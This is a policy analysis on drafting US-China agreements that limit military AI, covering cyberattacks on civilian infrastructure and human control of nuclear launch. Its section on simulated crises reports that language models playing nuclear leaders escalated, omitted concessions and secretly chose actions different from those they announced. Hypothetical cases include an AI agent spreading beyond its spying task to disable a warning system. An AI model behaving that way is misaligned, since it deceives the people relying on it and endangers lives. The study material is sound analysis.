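What a government wants can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Neither country's leaders seem to want software to launch nuclear weapons. But if American officers came to believe that China had automated its launch decisions to respond within seconds, some would argue for doing the same. Each government may prefer to have humans make launch decisions only as long as the other does. A promise can then matter even though neither side wants to automate first, because it gives each a reason to expect restraint from the other. That reassurance is limited when neither can check, and it would grow if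 they found some evidence to exchange.

Easy promises can also be a starting point for harder ones. Scharre and Lamberth find that successful agreements often build on earlier ones. For example, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible, and modern bans on chemical weapons drew on much older rules against poison. But the same public mood may have produced both agreements in each pair, so the sequence alone does not prove that the first caused the second. Jiang's proposal for a shared definition of human control does build on the Lima sentence.

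The claim that promises that are easy to make lead to further talks has less support so far. The Lima statement created no forum, and the 2026 dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Two years after Lima, the governments have not jointly extended the sentence to anything else.

NIPP also warns that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect an agreement. A promise that requires little of either government carries some of that risk, because leaders can present it as an achievement and put off harder subjects. The governments could reduce the risk by setting a date to discuss a specific next use. If they chose attacks on nuclear command, even a refusal would be informative, because it would show that the refusing government wanted to keep that option.

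## How to define a prohibited use of a general-purpose system

Once negotiators have chosen a use to restrict, they have to define it in a way that excludes everything they want to allow. That is hard with AI because the same model can write software for designing a vaccine and software for shutting down a power station, and an inspector couldn't tell from its weights which it had written. Sometimes even the output isn't enough to distinguish a prohibited use from an allowed one. The researchers who had GLM-5.3 turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks did what a criminal would do, but they did it to measure a risk.

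### Four ways to draw the line

Drafters can define a forbidden use by its purpose, by its function or target, by its effect, or with a closed list of acts.

| Method | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No use of AI in order to harm civilians | Techniques nobody had thought of when the text was written | Accidents, and anyone who can hide or disguise the purpose |
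| Function or target | No use of AI inside the other country's power grid controls | Acts that an investigator can recognise without knowing the motive | The same harm done to a target that the text leaves out |
| Effect | No use of AI that cuts off the public's electricity | Accidents, and systems that cause harm nobody ordered | Preparations, failed attempts and harm below the threshold |
| Closed list | No use of AI for any of eight named acts | Exactly what the parties agreed on | Anything invented later |

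Earlier agreements had several of these weaknesses. The 2015 pledge on cyber theft depended on the purpose of the theft, the 1899 ban on gas named only projectiles, and the Environmental Modification Convention set a high threshold for effects. Drafters can reduce these problems by combining methods, as the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

### The general purpose criterion

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but it was also used to kill soldiers in 1915. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not ban such chemicals, and a list of known war gases would have left out new ones. They instead adopted the general purpose criterion, which treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

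The rule is in Article II of the Convention, whose text the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty, publishes. An inspector applying it to a drum of liquid would go through three steps:

1. Is the liquid a toxic chemical, meaning one whose chemical action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals? Chemicals used to make toxic ones, called precursors, count too.
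2. Does the holder intend it for a permitted purpose? The Convention permits peaceful purposes such as industry, farming and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, and law enforcement.
3. Do the type and quantity fit that purpose?

If the liquid is toxic and the answer to either of the other questions is no, the drum is a chemical weapon, even if nobody has put the liquid into a shell. The Convention separately covers munitions and equipment "specifically designed" for chemical attack.

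The Chemical Weapons Convention lists permitted purposes and forbids all others. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that it never defines "chemical weapons purposes". A government caught with a suspicious stock of chemicals therefore has to name a permitted purpose that explains it. AI models have too many legitimate uses to list, but drafters could list the permitted reasons for a particular act. For example, very few people have a good reason to enter the control system of a foreign power station, so the list for that act would be short.

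#### The quantity test and the schedules

The quantity test gives inspectors some measurable evidence of intent. A waterworks may need tonnes of chlorine, but a laboratory that tests gas masks cannot justify tonnes of sarin. The Convention caps a country's total holdings of the most dangerous group of chemicals at one tonne.

The number of copies of an AI model someone has doesn't reveal their purpose, because one copy is enough to help develop a vaccine or carry out an attack, and a second costs almost nothing. Computing power is also a poor guide, since a large cluster may be serving millions of ordinary customers. Drafters need other observable signs, such as whose network someone entered, whether the owner had agreed, and whether they copied documents or collected passwords for operating machinery.

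The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that countries have used or developed as weapons, or that pose a high risk and have little or no other use, according to the WTO. A chemical can count as a weapon under the Convention without being on a schedule. Chlorine is on none of them, but dropping it on a Syrian town was still a chemical attack. The Novichok nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was also unlisted, and member states added agents of that type only after the attack.

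This division would suit an agreement on AI. A general clause can state the prohibition, and an annex can list the systems or incidents that the two governments will report on. Officials can then update the annex as the technology changes without reopening the clause, which still forbids a new technique while they negotiate whether to list it.

#### The dispute over riot-control agents

The criterion works less well when governments disagree about whether a purpose is permitted. The Convention allows police to use tear gas against crowds as law enforcement. Tear gas is a riot-control agent, which the Convention defines as an unscheduled chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. But each party promises, in a paragraph that NTI reproduces, not to use riot-control agents "as a method of warfare". The Convention defines neither "method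 of warfare" nor "law enforcement".

The United States has long held that its forces may use tear gas in war for some defensive purposes that save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners or rescuing people. Many other parties read the ban more strictly. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement. The member states decided only in 2021, over Russia's opposition, that spraying chemicals which act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement.

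*Chemical Warfare Agents*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, acknowledges that governments cannot always agree on whether a programme is defensive or offensive. The United States and China would have the same trouble with an AI agreement that exempted "defensive cyber operations", because breaking into an attacker's network can be a form of defence. They should list the defensive acts they mean to allow.

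### The European Union's list of banned practices

Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act is the most detailed list of banned AI uses. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* emphasises that the bans apply to practices, not to the technology itself. This makes them useful to someone drafting a use-based commitment, although most also restrict selling or supplying a system for the banned practice.

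Article 5 is a closed list, but its entries use all the other drafting methods:

- The ban on emotion recognition names a function and two places, work and school.
- The ban on social scoring depends on an effect, which is unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the original data.
- The ban on manipulation combines a technique with an "objective" or an "effect", and requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

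#### How the exceptions work

Some exceptions depend on purpose. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Other exceptions depend on a single word. The law forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime "solely" from a profile or personality traits, so software may still support a human assessment that rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

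The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has the most elaborate exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. Police must also notify regulators of each use. These procedures leave a record that others can check, which a bare exception for "serious threats" would not. But no judge has authority over two rival states, so an exception that relied on each country's own approval would offer much less protection.

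The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, explain how the bans apply to general-purpose systems. Users must not use such a system for a banned purpose or bypass its safeguards to do so. Suppliers should build in reasonable safeguards and forbid banned uses in their terms. But a supplier often cannot know whether a customer is using the system to read emotions in an office or in a clinic. In such cases, the Commission mainly expects the supplier to give clear instructions and act on reported misuse.

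#### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The amendment sets different tests for suppliers and users. A supplier breaks the law if it intends its system to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

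It is unclear how the supplier's test applies to open-weight models, whose trained refusals users can often remove. If removing them counts as a significant modification, a developer can publish a model with weak protections and blame whoever altered it, but if it doesn't, few open models could meet the standard. The regulation says only that corrective measures should take account of how a developer released the system, including whether the release was open-source.

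*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But in early 2026, a year after the original bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement action. The bans' detailed wording is therefore largely untested.

#### The military exclusion

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not on who uses the system. A private company that runs live facial recognition for a spy agency is therefore exempt, but the Act does apply if an army lends its system to the police to investigate ordinary crime. If a company sells one system for both national security and ordinary policing, the Act applies to the system, but a spy agency may still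 use it for national security.

Article 5 therefore offers no precedent for getting armed forces to give anything up, and none of its bans concerns cyberattacks. Its wording can still help in drafting a promise between the United States and China, particularly how it treats contractors and unintended harm.

### Drafting a clause on civilian infrastructure

Even if the two governments agreed in principle that "neither side will use AI to attack the other's civilian infrastructure," almost every word of that commitment could cause a dispute.

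**The actor.** "Side" could mean a government or everyone in a country. The clause should say "government", because a government can make this promise only for people it controls. Contractors need their own rule, and a good starting point is the Commission's guidelines, which treat an organisation as the user of a system even when outside staff operate it on the organisation's behalf and under its control. But a government could say that a contractor who exceeded orders was no longer under its control. The word "knowingly" in the 2015 pledge offered a similar excuse. The clause should make each government answer for anyone it hires, directs or equips for cyber operations, even when they exceed their instructions.

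**AI's role.** Attackers might let an AI system run a whole operation or use one only to write a convincing email, so a ban on AI-enabled attacks has to say how much AI use counts. Requiring AI to have made a decisive difference would not settle this, because nobody could reliably reconstruct how the attack would have gone without it. The victim may not even be able to tell whether the attackers used AI. The governments could agree to presume that AI was used unless the accused government proved otherwise, but it could prove that only by admitting the attack. The simplest solution is to cover cyber operations "with or without AI". This promise is harder to accept, because each government gives up a kind of sabotage and not just one tool for it.

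The laws of war define an "attack" as an act of violence, and governments disagree about whether that includes switching off a service without breaking anything. The clause should instead name the prohibited result, an interruption of a service to the public. Limiting the ban to "widespread" interruptions would permit a trial run on a small town, and banning any disturbance at all would make it a breach to slow down a website.

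**Preparation and espionage.** The clause can leave ordinary spying alone but forbid anyone to enter the other country's control systems, the computers that open valves and switch currents, or collect the means to enter them, without the owner's permission. If it covered only interruptions, a government could install everything it needed for a blackout and wait. A ban on all preparation would go too far, because it would forbid writing attack software at home, which nobody could check and which defenders also do to test their own networks. Control systems are a better place to draw the line because a spy can learn a good deal from a power company's emails, but has little use for its control passwords except to prepare sabotage. The Chinese hackers whom American agencies described in February 2024 would have broken this rule, and so would any American unit doing the same in China.

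**The target.** A short closed list would be a clearer way to define "civilian" than either country's official list of critical infrastructure. Those lists can't define it, because both include defence industries. Electricity, water, hospitals and payments are good candidates for the short list, since civilians in both countries depend on them every day. Many of these facilities also supply the armed forces, so the clause should protect any that serve the public.

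The European rules offer two models for handling intent. The 2026 ban requires a user to have a forbidden purpose, whereas the ban on manipulation also covers unintended harm, including harm from a system that learns manipulative techniques during training. A test based on effects suits rival governments better, because neither can read the other's orders and an AI agent may cause damage that nobody ordered. But it also turns an honest mistake into a breach. For manipulation, the Commission excuses incidental behaviour if the supplier took proper precautions. Neither government could check precautions inside the other's cyber command, so the clause should require the responsible government to stop the damage, admit it and help with repairs.

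Armed forces want to keep this option for wartime, so the clause can exclude an armed conflict already under way between the two countries, during which the laws of war still apply. But it should cover an operation that starts such a conflict. Otherwise a government could black out a city and claim the exclusion by declaring that the war had begun.

The final text would read:

1. Neither government will carry out a cyber operation, with or without AI, that interrupts the supply of electricity, water, hospital care or payment services to the public in the other country.
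2. Neither government will enter the control systems of those services without the owner's permission, or collect passwords or plant software for doing so.
3. Each government answers for its own agencies, for anyone it hires, directs or equips for cyber operations, and for the AI systems they run, even when any of these exceed their instructions.
4. This commitment applies whatever the purpose of the operation. A government that causes an interruption by accident will stop it, tell the other government and help to repair the damage.
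5. This commitment protects facilities that also serve the armed forces, if they supply the public.
6. This commitment does not apply during an armed conflict between the two countries, but it does apply to an operation that starts one.

#### Five borderline cases

All five cases take place in peacetime.

| Case | First draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| A spy uses a model to map a power grid's control network and copies the operators' passwords, but switches nothing off | Probably allowed, since nobody has attacked anything | Forbidden by paragraph 2 |
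| A cyber unit disables a substation that supplies both a naval base and a town | Disputed: the attacker calls it a military target | Forbidden by paragraphs 1 and 5 |
| Military hackers cut off a city's water with software they wrote by hand, after using a model to write the email that got them in | Disputed: AI played a small part | Forbidden by paragraph 1 |
| A contractor hired to copy hospital files uses an AI agent, which crashes the hospital's computers and halts treatment | Disputed: the government neither did it nor wanted it | Forbidden by paragraphs 1, 3 and 4 |
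| A criminal gang with no government ties uses a downloaded model to lock a hospital's files for ransom | Unclear, if "side" can mean a country | Not covered |

The final text settles each case if the facts are known, but it does not help establish who disabled the substation. It also leaves some doubt about hospitals, where the same computers may hold patients' files and run their treatment, so an intruder who only wanted to read the files might break paragraph 2. The commitment does not cover the gang, so a separate duty of due diligence has to deal with such attacks.

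Negotiators may be unable to agree on a clause this strict, mainly because of paragraph 2. If so, they should choose a narrow promise to leave hospitals alone over the original sentence, which appears to protect everything but is unclear in almost all of the cases.

### When vague wording helps

Precise definitions take time to negotiate. A detailed text can also become outdated, and a rival can use it to learn exactly what remains legal. Vague wording is useful when both governments agree on the main cases and differ only about cases that may never arise. The Lima statement did not define "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but both governments presumably understood that software must not order a launch. If they had argued over every stage of a launch, they might not have reached an agreement.

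A vague prohibition is dangerous when the two governments expect it to require different behaviour in situations likely to occur soon. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed at the United Nations that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure by cyber means "contrary to [their] obligations under international law". Everyone could accept this wording because it left open what international law forbids. Two years later a successor group failed to agree on how that law applies to cyber operations.

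Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding has a similar problem. AsiaOne paraphrased it as covering military decisions "that use artificial intelligence". Read literally, that phrase covers a supply officer's decision to order fuel using AI software, which surely neither leader meant to include.

Translation can hide disagreements too. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". An American negotiator may think a promise to reduce AI safety risks is about accidents and systems that escape control, while the Chinese version could also cover threats to political stability. The two governments also hadn't settled on one name for their subject by November, when Bessent was still calling the talks a dialogue on "superintelligence", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

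Even an accurate translation doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. In a 2018 paper for a United Nations meeting, China listed a much narrower set of characteristics for lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. A drone that chooses its own targets but has a recall button is autonomous by the American definition but not by the Chinese one. Both governments could sign a ban on "autonomous weapons", and China could keep building that drone while believing it was complying.

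To find such differences before they sign, the two delegations could each write down, in their own language, how the draft applies to the same set of cases, and then compare answers. Loose wording will probably do little harm where the answers match. If they differ on something either armed force might do next year, the two sides should settle the point in the text or openly exclude it. They could attach the agreed answers as an understanding, as the negotiators of the Environmental Modification Convention did for "widespread" and "long-lasting". They could also make both language versions equally authoritative.

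## How to specify human control over nuclear and other military decisions

In November 2026 Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control and Bessent of keeping humans "involved", but neither defined his term. Drafters have to specify which decisions a person must make and what that person needs to be able to refuse. Nuclear weapons are a good place to start because armed forces already divide a nuclear decision into separate steps.

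### From sensor to launch

Suppose a satellite detects the heat of rockets rising from a foreign missile field. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take less than 15 minutes. In that time, officers must find out whether the attack is real, the leader must hear the options and choose, and crews must check the order and carry it out. An American president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

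| Stage | What happens | Where AI could enter | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Satellites and radars pick up a launch | Telling a missile from sunlight, a fire or a space rocket | No |
| Warning | A command centre reports a possible attack | Raising the alarm and counting the missiles | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and who launched it | Estimating how likely the attack is to be real | No |
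| Options | Advisers present possible replies | Drafting and ranking the replies | No |
| Decision | The leader chooses | Choosing in the leader's place | Yes |
| Order | Staff send a coded order and crews check it | Sending, checking or rerouting the order | Unclear |
| Launch | Crews fire the weapons | Firing them or changing their targets | Unclear |

The sentence in the White House readout would allow a government to let software handle every stage before the decision, as long as the leader made the decision itself.

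A Soviet false alarm shows how much can depend on the earlier stages. On 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and radar had not confirmed the launch. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, with no authority to launch anything, and under the Lima sentence either government could give that job to software.

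The sentence also leaves open when the human has to decide. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, once someone had switched it on in a crisis, it looked for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, it passed the power to launch to officers in a bunker. A country could build a newer version without those officers and argue that a human had made the decision by switching it on.

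AI is already moving into the stages before the decision. The US Defense Department's plan for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces, known as JADC2, divides the work into "sense", "make sense" and "act". According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI is central to "make sense", where it analyses incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. The paper also lists bringing in nuclear command and communications as one of the plan's five priorities. Neither this use of AI nor the nuclear integration conflicts with the Lima sentence.

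### What other texts would add

Several existing texts go further than the Lima sentence in one direction or another.

| Text | What it asks for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French commitment, 2022 | Human control and involvement in every critical action before and after a nuclear decision | Does not define "critical" |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI must not weaken the rule that people carry out the president's nuclear decisions | Leaves out warning and assessment |
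| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | Not binding; the United States and Russia voted against it |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Does not require a person to approve each target |
| China's paper on autonomous weapons, 2022 | A ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons | Almost no real weapon fits the description |

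The three Western nuclear powers promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the assessment that Petrov made, and "executing" covers the order and the launch. Of the texts in the table, this wording is the best starting point for a longer version of the Lima sentence. Its weakness is the word "critical", because a government that had automated its first alarm could say that the alarm wasn't critical if an officer looked at it afterwards.

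The American defence act is more specific about the last stages. Under the act, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision takes "positive human actions". This fills an important gap in the Lima sentence, because a forged or altered order could start a war that no leader had chosen. But the passage is a statement of American policy, which Congress can change, and is not a commitment to China.

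The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted the resolution on AI in nuclear command in autumn 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it despite having promised much the same thing in 2022, so its vote probably reflects objections to the text or the forum more than a wish to automate nuclear command. Negotiators should not count on the UN to supply wording that Washington will accept.

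The last two texts in the table concern weapons in general. Under the American directive, a commander can exercise "appropriate" judgement by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. China's 2022 paper builds on the narrow definition China offered in 2018. Under it, a weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, runs without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and teaches itself to exceed human expectations. No army would want such a weapon, so giving it up would be no sacrifice.

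China's paper is more useful on the weapons it accepts. It requires that people be able to suspend them at any time. Under the American directive, a weapon must break off an attack or request further instructions if it can't stay within the limits of time and area its commander set. The two governments therefore already roughly agree that a person should set limits and that a weapon should stop when it can no longer keep to them.

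### The decision in Geneva on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, negotiating a treaty on these weapons seemed to have wide support. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October. A Peruvian ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

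The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block a text. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by Friday 20 November the talks had run into overtime and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

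States agreed to draft something, but not on what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Russia or the United States can still veto a binding version. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 and blames Russia for the failure. Løvold, who favours a treaty, also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text. If Løvold is right, American diplomats were resisting international rules in Geneva in the same week that Bessent announced that no major military operation should begin without a human.

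The two positions are compatible. But the Geneva talks will not produce an agreed definition of human control before 2028, and may not produce one then, so US and Chinese negotiators will have to write their own.

### Whether approval amounts to control

A person who must approve a decision controls it only if they would sometimes refuse. Every text so far assumes that requiring approval is enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people, even though human operators were present and could have intervened. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents to a mixture of machine and human failures, including an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

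Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting trustworthy advice from a machine, is called algorithm aversion, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it.

#### The aircraft experiments

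Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people defer to a machine in a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person looked at pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI system, whether it had finished its testing, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds there was no advice.

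People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew least switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with moderate knowledge 25 per cent and those who knew most 16 per cent. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people trust it more, while knowing a lot seems to make them more careful, which is a reason to train the officers who will use these systems.

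The 23 per cent counts people who sensibly took good advice along with those who took bad advice, so it does not measure error. The participants were also ordinary members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed both problems in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, looking at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see that the advice was wrong.

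| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right (share of all rounds analysed) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely to be misled, but just as likely to reject good advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested. This is sensible, but it means they would most trust the kind of system that a nuclear command would install.

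These results can't be applied directly to a missile-warning centre. Nobody's life depended on the answers, the cadets were students earning a little course credit, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. The experiment also could not test what happens when a machine gives no warning and the person fails to notice a danger. But it shows that training is associated with better judgement, and that even trained people sometimes accept a wrong answer they could have checked.

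#### How deference changes the risk

A simple calculation shows why the rate of acceptance matters so much. If *f* is the share of a machine's warnings that are false and *a* is the share of false warnings that officers accept, then the share of all warnings that lead to an error is

*f* × *a*

The numbers below are only for illustration.

| False warnings | Share that officers accept | Errors per 10,000 warnings |
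|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 9 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 90% | 1.8 |

The first two rows describe the same machine and the same formal rule requiring an officer's approval. When officers stop questioning the machine's output, errors become nine times as frequent.

In the last row, engineers have made the machine five times as reliable, but the result is still worse than in the first row because officers have come to trust it. This can happen in practice. Kahn and colleagues note that earlier studies found people make more of these mistakes with a machine that is always very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

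A second officer helps only if that officer has different information from the first. If each officer accepts 10 per cent of false warnings and they judge independently, the chance that both accept a false warning is 1 per cent, and errors fall from 1 in 10,000 warnings to 1 in 100,000. If both look at the same screen and the second always agrees with the first, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

These figures understate the danger for nuclear attack. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so every warning of such an attack has been false. Only people's refusal to accept these warnings has prevented an error, so the error rate for them equals *a*.

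#### Language models in simulated crises

Officers may also defer to AI recommendations. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

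At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model made a concession, even when losing. The mildest step any of them took was to return to the starting position, which they chose in 6.9 per cent of moves. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two games a random "accident" built into the simulation escalated a slightly less severe move by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

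GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and won none of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. An officer who had tested it in an exercise without a deadline would have had a poor idea of what it would advise in a real crisis, when there is always a deadline.

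The rules of the game explain part of this aggression. In each turn the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so avoiding escalation was a poor strategy. The models were also told that one of the fictional leaders was a risk-taker. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three. The models also played leaders rather than advisers.

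The 95 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast of what an AI adviser would recommend in a real war. Two other findings are more useful to a drafter. A model's restraint can depend on how someone describes the situation, and a model may leave concessions off its list of options. A leader choosing from such a list would still have made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires, but without hearing the option that might have ended the crisis. Armed forces could check for such omissions before they adopt a model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, tests models on arms control as well as escalation.

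### A stronger nuclear clause

Petrov had a few minutes, some knowledge that did not come from the satellites, and the freedom to report that the machine was wrong. A clause that protects human control should guarantee the same three things to the people who now do his job. It could read:

1. Only a person with lawful authority may decide to use nuclear weapons. Neither government will set a system to launch them by itself if certain conditions arise.
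2. Before officers report a nuclear attack as confirmed, they will check the warning against at least one source that does not share its sensors, data or AI model.
3. Each government will set a minimum time for this check. If officers cannot complete it, they will report the warning as unconfirmed, and nobody will order a launch on an unconfirmed warning alone.
4. An officer may decline to confirm a warning without being punished for it. No system will treat silence or a missed deadline as approval.
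5. Anyone who presents options prepared with AI will say so, and will include at least one that does not use nuclear weapons.
6. People will issue, check and carry out every launch order. No AI system will issue or alter one.

Paragraph 1 rules out a fully automatic Perimeter but would allow the original system, in which officers made the final decision. Paragraph 2 covers the case of two officers looking at the same screen. A second AI model trained on the same data would not count as independent, because it could make the same mistake.

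Paragraph 4 gives the officers who assess a warning the power to refuse. It doesn't give launch crews a veto over a lawful order from the president, since the United States would certainly reject such a veto.

Paragraph 3 will be the hardest to agree on. The United States keeps land-based missiles ready to launch before an incoming attack can destroy them, and a commander could object that a minimum time for checking would help an enemy who struck quickly. But American submarines at sea would survive such an attack, so the United States could still retaliate even if it waited and lost some of its land-based missiles. The US Defense Department believes China is preparing to launch on warning as well. If China fired in response to a false alarm, it would break its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, so Beijing has its own reason to accept the paragraph.

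Most of these rules concern procedures inside secret command centres, and the two governments would have to work out separately what evidence of compliance they could show each other.

### Applying the standard to "major military actions"

Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding extends human involvement to ordinary warfare. According to AsiaOne, he said it also included other safeguards but did not describe them. To turn the understanding into a rule, the two governments would have to define what makes an action "major" and what the human has to do.

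A list of operations would define "major" better than a measure of size, because one missile fired at a warship can start a war. The list could cover any attack by one country on the other's territory, armed forces, ships, aircraft or satellites, and any operation that disrupts the other's nuclear command. It would leave out operations against third countries, because neither government is likely to give the other a say in those and they carry less risk of a war between the two.

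The human's role in other military decisions could be specified as in the nuclear clause, but with shorter times. An authorised commander would have to approve the particular operation, including its area, duration and kinds of target. The commander would need time to check the proposal against a source other than the system that produced it. The commander would also have to be able to stop the operation for as long as the weapons can still be recalled. China's 2022 paper and the American directive already point towards such limits.

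Ships and bases also need an exception for automatic defences, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to react. The exception should cover missiles and drones but not aircraft that may have people on board. Automatic defences can still mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as a Patriot battery did with a British jet. A government that shoots down a crewed aircraft by mistake should therefore have to say so at once.

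| Case | Bessent's wording: "a human being involved" | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| A commander sends drones to attack the other country's warships in a marked area for two hours, after checking the area by other means, and can recall them | Allowed | Allowed |
| One officer approves 1,000 targets chosen by AI in a ten-hour shift | Allowed | Forbidden: 36 seconds per target is too short for a check |
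| An AI agent sent to spy on a naval network spreads to a missile-warning system and shuts it down | Disputed: a human began the operation | Forbidden: nobody approved that attack |
| A ship's defences automatically shoot down an incoming missile | Disputed: the crew only switched them on | Allowed by the exception |

Armed forces will care most about the case of the officer with 1,000 targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps find and identify targets, needed 20 people to match a targeting team of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly did in minutes work that had taken hours or days. Much of the military value of such systems comes from saving human time, and the proposed standard would require armed forces to give up some of that saving.

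Both governments may refuse to apply the strict standard to ordinary warfare. In that case, they could keep it for nuclear weapons and for attacks on nuclear command, and require only a named commander, set limits and a way to stop the operation for everything else on the list. If they can't agree even on the nuclear clause, paragraphs 1 and 2 are the most important to keep. Neither would slow a response to a real attack by much. Together they would rule out a launch that no person had chosen and make it less likely that a leader would order one because of a single faulty machine.

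## How to make states answer for misuse by private users

A rule that a human must approve an attack restrains an army but not a criminal who has downloaded a model. Governments can still promise each other that they will act on warnings about such criminals and regulate the companies whose services these criminals need.

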